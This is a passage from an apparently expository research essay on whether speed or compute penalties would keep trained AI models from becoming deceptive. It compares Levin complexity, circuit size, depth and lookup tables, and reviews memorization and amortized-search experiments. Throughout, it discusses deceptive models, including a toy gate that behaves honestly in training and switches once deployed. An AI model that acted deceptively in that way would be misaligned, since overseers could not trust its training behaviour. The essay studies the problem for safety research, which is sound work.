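Penalizing only time also fails to define a probability distribution over programs, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out. Adding data that a program never reads makes it longer but not slower, so each fast program has infinitely many equally fast variants. These all get the same weight, which makes the total infinite. A network with a fixed number of parameters avoids this problem because those parameters have only finitely many possible settings. But the penalty still gives the same weight to all settings with the same running time, however much the network has memorized.

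Gradient descent might supply the missing term through its own bias towards simple functions. Suppose this bias adds a penalty of $a$ per bit of description, so that training in effect minimizes $L + a|p| + \lambda T$. All three programs answer correctly, so only the ratio $\lambda/a$ affects the choice between them. Training favours the table when this ratio exceeds 1,056 bits per step, which means $\lambda$ must exceed 1,056 if $a = 1$, but only about 10.6 if $a = 0.01$. An engineer sets $\lambda$ without knowing $a$, and a single number may not describe the bias well.

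An experiment by Shaw and colleagues suggests that gradient descent can be bad at finding short descriptions. They trained small networks, similar to language models, to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and added an estimate of the weights' description length to the loss. Networks that started from random weights learned the training data perfectly, but their weights took about 2.8 million bits to describe. They were right on only 60.4 percent of strings outside the training distribution, compared with 56.4 percent without the description-length term. A network that started from hand-built weights took only about 870 bits to describe and got every string right.

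The loss therefore strongly favoured the short solution, but training from a random start didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues investigated the cause in a simpler network. Their estimate of length is low when the weights cluster tightly around several values, as they did in the hand-built solution, but training had merged the clusters into one. Counting 1s is known to be difficult for this kind of network, so the result may not apply to ordinary tasks. Shaw and colleagues also cite work showing that many trained networks can be compressed to far fewer bits than their number of weights suggests, so gradient descent probably has some bias towards short descriptions. We don't know how strong that bias is compared with a given compute penalty.

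### The tuning problem

Arguments that a speed prior could prevent deception often show only that some balance between speed and simplicity would work. *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that this helps little if nobody knows how to find that balance. A strong penalty on computation time selects a lookup table. Adding a penalty on description length prevents this, but an honest model may need a longer description than a deceptive one, for example because its developers' goal is complicated.

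Suppose a deceptive program is 10,000 bits long and takes 100,000 steps. An honest program takes 1,000 fewer steps but is 500 bits longer. Under Levin complexity, the time saved is worth only 0.014 bits, so the deceptive program wins. Under $|p| + \lambda T$, the honest program beats it if $\lambda$ is above 0.5 bits per step, but loses to the lookup table from the previous example if $\lambda$ is above about 10.5. An engineer would have to choose a value between these limits without being able to measure any of the program lengths.

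A flat charge may also fail to select the honest program at any value, even though that program is faster than the deceptive one and far shorter than the table. If the honest program needs 50,000 more bits than the deceptive one, it beats the deceptive one only when the charge is above 50 bits per step, but the table beats the honest program whenever the charge is above about 10.

The best balance between simplicity and speed may also depend on what the model has to predict. *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes that the equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate, which favours simplicity over speed. Brains have a lot of memory but are slow at serial computation, and evolution selected them to use little energy, so a prior with more weight on speed might predict their behaviour better.

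### What counts as a step

Running time also depends on the machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. To check whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, a machine with two tapes can copy the 0s onto the second tape, then move back through them as it reads the 1s. This takes time proportional to the string's length, $N$.

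With one tape, the machine has to move back and forth. An efficient method crosses out every other 0 and every other 1 on each pass and checks that the number of remaining symbols is even. This takes about $\log_2 N$ passes and on the order of $N \log N$ steps in total, and no one-tape machine can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For a million symbols, the one-tape machine takes roughly twenty times as long.

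Under Levin complexity, a twentyfold slowdown adds 4.3 bits to a program's score. Under a flat charge of $\lambda = 0.001$ bits per step, 19 million additional steps add 19,000 bits. Switching to a machine that runs every program at half speed adds one bit to each program's score under Levin complexity, so the ranking stays the same. Under the flat charge, the switch doubles each program's time penalty, which can change the ranking unless the engineer halves $\lambda$.

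Levin showed that some machines are optimal for $Kt$, meaning no other machine lowers the complexity of any string by more than a constant. Differences between ordinary machines can be larger, but computer scientists generally assume that any reasonable machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If every running time in the earlier example were squared, the search program's time penalty under Levin complexity would rise from 30 bits to 60, and the program would still have the lowest score. With a flat penalty per step, the value of $\lambda$ above which the direct algorithm beats the search would fall from $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to about $7 \times 10^{-16}$.

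The machine also affects what researchers can prove about computing Levin complexity ($Kt$). *The program is still there* (2026) describes a result by Brandt that no algorithm can decide in linear time whether a string's $Kt$ is below a given limit. On machines that can simulate any program with only a constant-factor slowdown, quadratic time isn't enough either.

### Circuit size and circuit depth

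A boolean circuit can't loop, so every operation needs its own gate. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Suppose each step of the search program and the direct algorithm becomes ten gates in series. The lookup table becomes a tree of switches in which each input bit halves the number of remaining answers.

| Program | Approximate circuit size | Approximate circuit depth |
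|---|---|---|
| Search | 10 billion gates | 10,000 gates |
| Direct algorithm | 10,000 gates | 10,000 gates |
| Lookup table | 3 million gates | 40 gates |

A penalty on circuit size therefore favours the direct algorithm, while a penalty on depth favours the table. Because a circuit can test all the candidates in parallel, the search is deeper than the direct algorithm only by the few gates that combine the results. A penalty on depth alone would therefore add little for the search. Depth does not always favour a table, though. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of checking whether a binary number is odd. This requires only the last bit, whereas a table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of entries.

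Circuit size avoids the table because it includes a charge for description length. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts the possible circuits. Each of $T$ gates is of one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two of the $T$ gates, so there are at most $(3T^2)^T$ circuits. Choosing one of them takes at most

$$T \log_2(3T^2) \text{ bits}.$$

A circuit with 10,000 gates can be described in about 280,000 bits. A small circuit always has a short description, unlike a fast program on a random-access machine, which can be very long.

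*Musings on the Speed Prior* concludes that circuit size, unlike running time, can define a probability distribution without a separate term for length, so there is no need to balance two terms. However, a fixed penalty per gate isn't enough if circuits can be any size. The number of circuits grows faster than exponentially with size, so weights of $e^{-\lambda T}$ for circuits with $T$ gates add up to infinity for any $\lambda$. The penalty per gate has to grow with the circuit, to about 28 bits at 10,000 gates and 41 at a million by Jacot's count. The post also acknowledges that nobody has shown that circuit size strikes the right balance for preventing deception.

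Circuit size has the opposite weakness to running time. Jacot expects it to do worse than description length on tasks where the program's running time far exceeds that length. A circuit needs a million copies of a rule that repeats a million times, and the 200-bit search program becomes a circuit of ten billion gates. A penalty on circuit size therefore makes a short but slow explanation very improbable.

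The compute penalties used in machine learning correspond to different measures. Pruning a component from a network removes both its FLOPs and its weights, so a FLOP penalty there acts much like a penalty on circuit size. An early-exit penalty on layers is closer to a penalty on depth. A looped model reuses its weights in each loop, so a penalty on loops penalizes time but not storage. The same is true of a token penalty. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router doesn't select adds weights without adding FLOPs.

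Training experiments also give a reason to distinguish a penalty on size from a penalty on depth. In experiments on double descent, a network's error on new data first falls as the network grows, then rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that selecting the smallest network that fits the data would therefore give the worst possible size. This evidence doesn't count against a penalty on depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. A commenter adds that these experiments vary width, which hardly changes speed if speed means depth.

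Another commenter proposes measuring time on a physically realistic machine, where gates take up space and signals take longer to travel along longer wires. In three dimensions, the time to reach any of $n$ stored items grows as $n^{1/3}$, or as $n^{1/2}$ if heat removal limits how densely the gates can be packed. For a table with a million entries, a lookup would take roughly 100 units of time on the first estimate and 1,000 on the second. On the second estimate, the table may be no faster than the direct algorithm, so a realistic time penalty could discourage very large tables without a separate length penalty.

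### All programs or one path

The speed prior adds up the contributions of every program that produces the data. Computing this sum is practical only for very small sets of programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* lists all 155 programs of up to three instructions in a language with five instructions. These programs produce 29 different patterns of behaviour on three inputs, and 106 of them never halt on any of these inputs. The same language has about 95 trillion programs that are exactly twenty instructions long.

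Gradient descent starts from one set of weights and follows the slope of the loss. A compute penalty changes that slope, but it helps only if a series of small changes to the weights leads to a faster network without raising the total loss too much. The networks halfway between one that searches and one that uses a direct algorithm may do neither well. Training may therefore never reach the network that is most probable under the implied prior.

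In PonderNet, the path that training takes can affect the result. As *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* points out, PonderNet's loss trains a step more when its stopping probability is higher, so a step that is slightly more likely early in training can become more likely still. This may be why such networks often settled on a single stopping step, even with an added term that rewards varied stopping times. Which step they settle on could then depend partly on the order of the training data, even though that order doesn't affect a finished network's total loss.

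A network's initial weights matter too. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that the most important prior for a neural network is the probability that randomly chosen initial weights produce a given function. In theoretical models of infinitely wide networks, training can leave the network's internal parts almost unchanged, so a fast circuit that is very unlikely at the start has almost no effect on the output. The commenter suggests writing useful circuits into some of the weights by hand before training. Shaw and colleagues' hand-built network is an extreme case, since its weights contained the whole solution from the start.

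Jacot gives some reason to think that training can still come close to the smallest circuit, even though finding it exactly seems hopeless because no known algorithm is much better than trying every circuit. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and defines a measure that grows with the size of the weights and with how strongly they affect the output. If this measure is small, most connections can be removed with little effect. He proves that minimizing it gives a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. The result applies to functions for which the required circuit grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks.

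That guarantee is loose. If it applied to the earlier example, where the direct algorithm needs 10,000 gates, it would allow a circuit of up to 100 million gates. That would rule out the search program but not the lookup table, which needs 3 million. Jacot has also not proved that gradient descent reaches the minimum of his measure, and he leaves finding a measure for which this can be proved to future work.

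## Why a charge for time alone favours a lookup table

A penalty on running time alone doesn't count storage, so retrieving an answer incurs a lower penalty than computing it whenever retrieval takes fewer steps. This is why the lookup table had the lowest time penalty of the three programs compared in the previous section. That table contained the right answer for all $2^{20}$ possible inputs, but the loss depends only on the training examples. With 10,000 examples, a table with 10,000 entries has no task loss, though it covers only about 1 percent of the possible inputs. If it answers "no" to everything else, and half the right answers are "yes", it does no better than chance on new inputs.

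A network can also memorize part of a computation. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* (2022) considers Boolean circuits under a penalty on depth. If an intermediate result is the same for every training input, the penalty favours using a constant in place of the gates that compute it. If the result varies and takes a long chain of gates to compute, the penalty favours replacing the chain with a table of the values that occurred in training.

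However, a depth penalty has no effect on gates that don't lengthen the longest chain. In a circuit of depth 10, a calculation of depth 9 that always gives the same result can feed into the last gate, and removing it would not make the circuit shallower. In the post's simplest example of deception, a gate outputs "false" throughout training and "true" once the model is in use. Replacing that gate with a constant would remove the deception, but a depth penalty favours the replacement only if the gate is on the longest chain.

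### Unrolled loops and bouncing spheres

Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives two examples of programs that run faster because they omit work the training data never require. One is loop unrolling, which he calls inlining. Suppose a program adds up a list held in ten memory slots, with zeros in the unused slots. A loop takes three steps per item: it adds the item, moves to the next slot and checks whether the list has ended. If no training list has more than five items, the program could instead add the first five slots directly, in five steps. When lists of one to five items are equally common, the loop averages nine steps, while the unrolled version always takes five. Given a list of six items, the unrolled version ignores the last one.

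Looped neural networks can fail in a similar way when they set their own number of steps. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested such a network on problems outside its training distribution. On Family task problems of six to nine hops, it took about 6.3 steps and was right 57 percent of the time. Low accuracy coincided with too few steps, although the number of steps is only a rough proxy for how far information travels through the network. PonderNet, however, succeeded on lists with more nonzero entries than any in training, so a penalty on steps doesn't always limit a looped network to the lengths in its training data.

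Hubinger's other example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing inside a cube. In training, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. A bias towards short programs favours one collision rule for every pair of spheres, because singling out certain pairs takes extra code. Checking only the pairs that collide in training is faster, so a bias towards fast programs favours that instead. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs, but if each sphere meets only six others, 300 checks per time step are enough. The faster program works until spheres from different parts of the cube start to mix, when it lets them pass through each other.

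This shortcut saves far more under a flat penalty than under Levin complexity. Cutting the checks from 4,950 to 300 saves at most 4 bits under Levin complexity, while listing the 300 pairs takes well over a thousand bits unless they follow a pattern. With a flat charge of 0.001 bits per check, the same cut saves 4,650 bits over a simulation of 1,000 time steps. The flat penalty can therefore favour the faulty program even when description length is also charged in full.

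Hubinger doubts that the problem is always so bad. A bias towards small circuits should still produce a program that handles collisions at new positions within a region. If the training data include enough mixing between regions, the program has to learn the general rule.

### How fast is a lookup table?

Whether a table is the fastest program depends on how long retrieval takes. The question arose from an earlier post by Hubinger, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which argued that a penalty on time can't guarantee an honest model. His argument requires a set of tasks for which the fastest program learns a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) instead of retrieving a stored one. In a footnote, he concedes that the minimal circuit will probably look like a lookup table at first, but he expects the table to become slower as the number of tasks grows, whereas a learning algorithm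 should take constant time per task.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments why the fastest program wouldn't contain the right policy from the start. People use machine learning because they can't write an image classifier by hand, but a directly written one would be faster if they could find it. Shah argued that if selecting the fastest program removes deception as unnecessary computation, it should also replace any search with the search's result. A program for several tasks could check which task it has been given and then run the stored policy for it.

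Shah also noted that a table may need few entries. In a deterministic environment, it only has to store the best sequence of actions, so a task of 50 moves takes 50 entries. If chance produces one of two outcomes after every move, the table needs an entry for each possible history, or about $10^{15}$ entries. Shah thought such a table might be too slow, but that a program could still store larger pieces of a solution and combine them.

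Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit must be small in width as well as depth, so a giant table would not be minimal. He also thought that even if only speed matters, some sets of tasks are too large for a table. For instance, he expected something like gradient descent to be the fastest way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. Shah agreed that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, but pointed out that real inputs are always finite. For large sets of tasks, he expected the fastest program to be a collection of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

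In *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, Carauleanu (2021) tried to determine whether the prior favours a lookup table or a learning algorithm by comparing how their description lengths and running times grow with the number of tasks. A table's description length grows linearly, and its lookup time grows logarithmically. He expected a learning algorithm's description length to grow only logarithmically, and its running time to be constant at first and roughly logarithmic in the end. Since he took the speed prior to penalize both length and time, it should eventually favour the learning algorithm as tasks are added. He acknowledged that a compressed table might also grow only logarithmically.

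The commenter leogao objected that a hash table has constant lookup time. A hash table calculates an entry's address directly from the input, without searching through the other entries. Carauleanu replied that a hash of fixed length has a limited number of possible values. Once the table has more entries than that, some must share an address, and avoiding this requires longer hashes.

Paul Christiano's comment shows why the answer depends on the model of computation. With an $n$-bit input and an $m$-bit output, a program needs at least $n + m$ operations to read the input and write the output, so no lookup table runs in constant time. But a learning algorithm has to read its input too. Telling a million inputs apart requires about 20 bits, whether the program then retrieves the answer or computes it. The logarithmic growth of lookup time therefore gives the learning algorithm no advantage.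 Christiano agreed that a table is always faster if the program can use as much or as little of its memory as it needs.

A circuit can't skip unused entries, because every gate counts towards its size whether or not a given input needs it. At about three gates per yes-or-no answer, a table with more than ten million entries would be larger than a learning algorithm of 30 million gates. Hubinger's claim that tables eventually incur the larger penalty is therefore right for circuit size, while Shah's objection is right for running time on a machine that can skip unused entries.

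If time is measured by circuit depth, a lookup table is slower only than functions with very shallow circuits, such as the test for odd numbers. A reply under *Musings on the Speed Prior* calls it a very mild assumption that realistic tasks are harder than that. Wire length is a stronger objection to the table, because retrieval slows down as the table grows.

The commenter who proposed the wire-length measure expects it to favour programs that break a problem into parts, but calls this an untested intuition. Two separate circuits of $N/2$ gates are easier to wire than one tangled circuit of $N-1$ gates, although a penalty on size alone would favour the tangled one.

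The best program may store some answers and compute others. The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on Carauleanu's post, gave the example of chess endgames. Complete tables of perfect play take petabytes, but a program of a few kilobytes can generate them. If the penalty covers both space and time, the best program would probably store the most frequent endgames and work out the rest when they come up.

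A short calculation shows where the boundary falls. Suppose an entry takes $b$ bits, training calls for it $k$ times, and retrieving it saves $\Delta t$ steps each time. If $\lambda$ is the charge in bits per step over all of training, the entry is worth storing when

$$\lambda\,k\,\Delta t > b.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, a 40-bit entry that saves 1,000 steps per use is worth storing if it is used more than 40 times during training. If the penalty ignores length, the right-hand side is zero, so any entry that saves a step even once is worth storing.

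### Charging for length and testing on new inputs

The obvious remedy is to penalize description length as well. In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Shavit (2022) imagines an exchange rate between bits of description and steps of computation. For most reasonable exchange rates, he expects storing a useful fact to add less to the total penalty than working it out again. An honest model could then store its developers' objective, while a simple deceptive model would have to work it out in every episode.

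But a low penalty on storage also favours a lookup table, so the remedy works only if the objective is worth storing and individual answers aren't. This is possible because the objective can be reused across episodes. Suppose that storing the objective takes 10,000 bits and working it out takes 1,000 steps in each of a million episodes. By the formula above, storing it lowers the total penalty when $\lambda$ is greater than 0.00001. If each episode poses a different question, and a 40-bit entry would save 1,000 steps on it, memorizing answers lowers the total penalty only when $\lambda$ is greater than 0.04. The upper limit is 4,000 times the lower one, which leaves a lot of room for error in choosing $\lambda$. These numbers are invented, and the calculation applies only to a deceptive model that doesn't also store the objective.

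A commenter on Shavit's post argued that a pure speed prior doesn't generalize at all and produces only a search tree containing the training data. Shavit agreed that the extreme case is useless but defended a moderate bias towards speed. For example, a Go program with good heuristics plays much better in a limited time than one that reasons abstractly. Such heuristics are a step towards a lookup table, which Shavit thinks is sometimes fine. He suggests that developers use the strongest bias towards speed that still lets the model do its task well. To apply this rule, they need a test that a lookup table would fail.

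In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese accepts that the fastest program may be a table, and suggests checking during training how well each program does on various test distributions. A commenter replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because most of the programs that pass would be the same kind of table with just enough extra entries to pass.

The objection is sound for an ideal search over all possible programs, because a table with 100 extra entries is nearly as fast as one without them. It is weaker for real training. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions that never affect the weights. A table without entries for them gets about 50 right by guessing, and the best of a thousand such tables would typically get about 66. The test would expose all of them, but it wouldn't help developers find a program that generalizes. If the test results influence the weights,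 the questions become training data, and the network can memorize their answers too.

The same commenter suspected that any bias against deception must make generalization worse. On this view, neural networks generalize because training approximately favours simple functions and the world is biased towards simplicity, so any other bias makes them generalize worse. Another participant replied that the speed prior also works in theory. Filan and colleagues' loss bounds support this reply, but their prior penalizes every bit of stored data, so the bounds don't extend to a penalty on time alone.

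### How much a network can memorize

The number of weights in a real network limits how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small language models on random tokens. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict the training tokens better than chance only by memorizing them. Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, specifying that token takes only 1 more bit, so the model has memorized 10 bits. Morris and colleagues trained on increasingly large datasets until the number of memorized bits stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

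Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, based on synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of a model stays unchanged. An adapter for a model with 1.5 billion weights stored 2.00 bits per weight. This may be an underestimate, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers that had to memorize one random label for each input.

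Even at the lowest of these figures, a model has plenty of room to memorize the answers in the kind of training that uses token penalties. Suppose it trains on 50,000 mathematics questions with 20-bit answers. Those million bits would fit in about 280,000 weights at 3.6 bits each, or 1.3 million at 0.785. The smaller reasoning models discussed earlier have 1.5 billion weights. In pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text, a model has room for only a small fraction of the data. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in two thousand.

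Memorizing doesn't seem to require many layers either. In half precision, an eight-layer model with 1.86 million weights stored 6.49 million bits, and a wider two-layer model with 2.12 million weights stored 7.76 million. Under a penalty on depth, engineers could therefore remove three quarters of the layers and widen the rest without reducing how much the model can memorize.

By contrast, a FLOP penalty that can remove weights reduces the room for stored answers. The 280,000 weights that hold a million bits take about 560,000 FLOPs in every forward pass, no matter how few of those answers the pass needs.

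### Double descent and grokking

These arguments do not show that training uses all the available capacity to memorize answers. As the previous section described, Hubinger argued from double descent that the smallest network able to fit its training data would generalize worst. In experiments on random strings and text, Morris and colleagues found that double descent begins when the data, measured in bits, exceed the network's capacity. Near that point, the network has barely enough capacity to memorize its examples.

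The reply that width is not speed answers this argument for only some compute penalties. Widening the eight-layer models of Morris and colleagues from 128 to 256 units multiplied the number of weights by 3.7, and FLOPs per token by roughly the same factor, without adding layers. A penalty on layers or loops therefore needn't push a network towards the worst size, but a FLOP penalty might if it makes the network narrower.

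Results from Song and Ye weaken the argument even for network size. They trained two-layer transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime $p$, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained each network on half of the possible questions and tested it on the other half. For $p = 113$, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so memorizing them should take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that were nearly perfect on both halves had slightly fewer weights than that. In this case, choosing the smallest network that fits the training data would select one that generalizes, but division has a short exact rule and many real tasks may not.

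Larger networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. The network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples, then learns to generalize much later. In an explanation that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023, as summarized by Song and Ye, one part of the network memorizes quickly, while another learns the general rule slowly but can produce its answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, then gradually shifts the network towards the general rule.

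Song and Ye wanted to know why small networks often skip the memorizing stage, even when they have enough capacity for it. They measured how long each network took to memorize random labels with the same number of bits as the real answers, and how long it took to generalize on the real task. Memorizing took about

$$12\,e^{11f}$$

passes through the data, where $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. At one tenth of capacity this is about 37 passes, and at one half it is about 3,100. A small network therefore has time to discover the rule before it can memorize the answers, while a large one memorizes first.

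Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking became consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but overestimated it by about 48 percent. The fitted formulas predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye did find consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

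All the times in these experiments are training times. Every network had two layers and took the same number of steps to answer, whether it had memorized the answer or learned the rule, so a penalty on steps could not have favoured memorizing. Grokking also suggests that a penalty on the size of the weights can counteract memorization, although weight size is not the same as description length. Song and Ye tried networks of different depths, but they could identify both grokking and the predicted crossover in only two comparisons, so the results were inconclusive.

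### Tests under a compute penalty

No published experiment seems to change only the compute penalty and measure how much a network memorizes. The closest may be one in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), which trained a looped network on a small dataset. Without a ponder cost, the network got every training example right but only 8.1 percent of unseen ones. With a ponder cost weighted at 0.001 and phased in during training, it got 99.6 percent of training examples and 6.0 percent of unseen ones right.

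The drop from 8.1 to 6.0 percent doesn't show that the penalty made memorization worse, because weight decay was also ten times as strong in the second case. The network had also memorized the whole training set without a ponder cost, so the penalty could hardly have increased memorization.

In another comparison from the same paper, phasing in the ponder cost reduced the number of steps by 34 percent and left accuracy at 57 percent. A single run with the full penalty from the start fell to 3.7 steps and 3.8 percent accuracy. A network that a severe penalty had turned into a lookup table should still score high on its training data, but a low overall score could come from either such a table or a network that failed to learn anything.

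A cleaner test would train identical networks at several penalty weights on data that mix random labels with labels that follow a rule. The method of Morris and colleagues could then measure how many bits of the random labels each network had stored, and testing each network on new examples would show whether it had learned the rule.

The evidence on token penalties is indirect but more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) penalized a long response only if the model could already solve the problem and had written a shorter response. This cut response length by 20 to 40 percent with similar or higher accuracy. A model trained only on mathematics also gave shorter responses in programming, instruction following and general knowledge without becoming less accurate. A table of answers to the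 mathematics questions would not have helped with those tasks.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a similar result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions unlike those in the training data. Its method shortened responses by 51 percent and had the highest accuracy of the methods compared. However, the models in these experiments already had general skills before the token penalty was applied, and preserving such skills under a penalty may be easier than learning them under one. The model also answered 31.3 percent of the GPQA questions without any written reasoning. Some of those answers may have been facts memorized in pretraining, which had no token penalty.

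## Moving search from run time into the weights

A table of memorized answers is no use on a question it doesn't contain. But training can also search for heuristics that work on new inputs and store those in the weights, so that the network answers without repeating the search. Both are forms of amortization, in which a long computation happens once and each later use is cheap. If training takes $C$ steps and each query to the finished network takes $c$ steps, the total for $n$ queries is

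$$C + nc.$$

A compute penalty counts only $c$.

Suppose a program answers each query with a search of $10^6$ steps, and $10^9$ steps of training would produce a network that answers in $10^3$. Training reduces the total number of steps for $n$ queries once $10^9 + 10^3 n < 10^6 n$, which happens after about 1,001 queries. For a single query, training would raise the total from a million steps to just over a billion. But a penalty of 0.001 per run-time step leaves out training, so the penalty per query falls from 1,000 to 1, which favours the trained network from the first query.

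Engineers limit the compute used in training, usually by choosing the number of updates in advance. But that limit is the same for every network that training might produce, so it doesn't affect which of them has the lowest loss.

Levin complexity includes the time spent on search, wherever the search takes place. For example, three programs could print a string that contains the answers to a million queries.

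| Program | Running time (steps) | Log₂ of time | Contents of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for every answer | $10^{12}$ | 39.9 | Search code |
| Contains the trained weights | $10^9$ | 29.9 | Weights, and code to run them |
| Trains first, then answers | $2 \times 10^9$ | 30.9 | Training code and any training data |

Storing the weights saves about 10 bits of time, and this saving doesn't grow with the number of queries. If the second program's description is more than 10 bits longer than the search code, the search program has the lower score. The third program doesn't store the weights, so it has to run the billion training steps that produce them. Its running time is therefore the full $C + nc$, and if its code were as short as the search code, it would overtake the search program after the same 1,001 queries.

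### Dividing the work between training and run time

*Risks from Learned Optimization* contains a simple model of this division of labour. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of optimization for itself uses up $f(x)$ of them, and training divides the rest among the situations. The optimization applied to each situation is then

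$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $P = 10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, then with 10 situations the best $x$ is 5, so the network does 5 of the 1,002.5 bits itself and training does the other 997.5. With 100 situations, the best $x$ is 50, and the network does 50 of the 125 bits. With 200 situations, all of the training goes into the network's ability to search. The network's share grows because a search at run time only has to deal with the current situation, whereas training has to prepare for all of them.

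Hubinger and colleagues note that $x$ has a maximum because a network has limited computation at run time. A blind search needs about $2^x$ tests to achieve $x$ bits, so a limit of roughly a thousand tests caps $x$ at 10. With 100 situations, the total then falls from 125 bits to 109, of which training does 99. This fits their hypothesis that time penalties favour precomputed heuristics. They don't claim that a limit on run time always prevents search, and they call the formula a toy model.

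Hubinger and colleagues also doubted that precomputation would be enough for every task. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined a neural network with a hand-coded tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. Without that search, they thought, a network would plausibly have to learn something like it internally to play chess well. Researchers have since trained strong chess networks that run without a tree search, and have examined one for signs of internal look-ahead.

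### Trading search for training in board games

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, moves search into the weights during training. A tree search improves on its neural network's choice of moves, and the network then learns from games played with the improved choices. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured to what extent additional training can replace the search that the trained program still does when it plays.

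The game was Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, always with a search of 64 nodes (positions in the search tree), and then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes at test time. On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could cut test-time compute about fifteenfold at the same playing strength. For a network of fixed size, a hundredfold increase in training would reduce a search of 225 nodes to one, the minimum.

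Jones had expected a much less favourable trade, because search at test time seemed to take so much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search at test time optimizes for one position, while training has to optimize for the whole distribution of positions. $N$ represents the same difference in the formula above.

The exchange can still take many queries to save compute overall. If the first round of training took $10^9$ steps and each query takes $10^6$, training ten times as long adds $9 \times 10^9$ steps and saves about 930,000 per query, so the savings exceed the added training after roughly 9,600 queries. Jones's rate comes from one game with simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of playing strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result doesn't cover trading training compute for search.

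### Chess without an explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put the results of a search into a network's weights. They used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, which searches through huge numbers of positions. For positions from 10 million human games, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict those estimates. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

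Against humans in fast online games, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was only 2299. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, of which only 1.33 percent started from positions in the training data, so it can't have relied on memorized answers. Its teacher, Stockfish, solved 99.8 percent and was about 400 rating points stronger in a tournament between the programs. Another engine, Leela Chess Zero, gained nearly 570 points when its network was combined with a tree search of 400 simulations, so training had not made that search unnecessary either.

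Stockfish used 8,864 days of single-processor time to produce the training data. Even if the network ran instantly, it would have to score 15.3 billion moves to save that much Stockfish time. At 30 legal moves per position, that is about 510 million positions.

The network also needs a lot of computation. It reads 79 tokens for each move it scores, which takes about 43 billion FLOPs at two per weight per token. Ruoss and colleagues say their models are too slow to be practical and would do badly in tournaments with limited computing. The experiment shows that a fixed number of layers can approximate a long search, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation at run time.

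The number of layers also matters. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks that had the same number of weights but different depths. Those with two and four layers solved 54.7 and 40.5 percent of the puzzles, while those with eight and sixteen solved 79.5 and 81.3 percent. The experiments on memorization suggested that storing random data requires few layers, but approximating Stockfish seems to need more. A strong penalty on depth could therefore prevent a network from learning the heuristics that would replace search.

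### Look-ahead inside one forward pass

A network without a tree search may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, running it without the engine's tree search. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in one forward pass. They selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not, because look-ahead seemed most likely in those puzzles.

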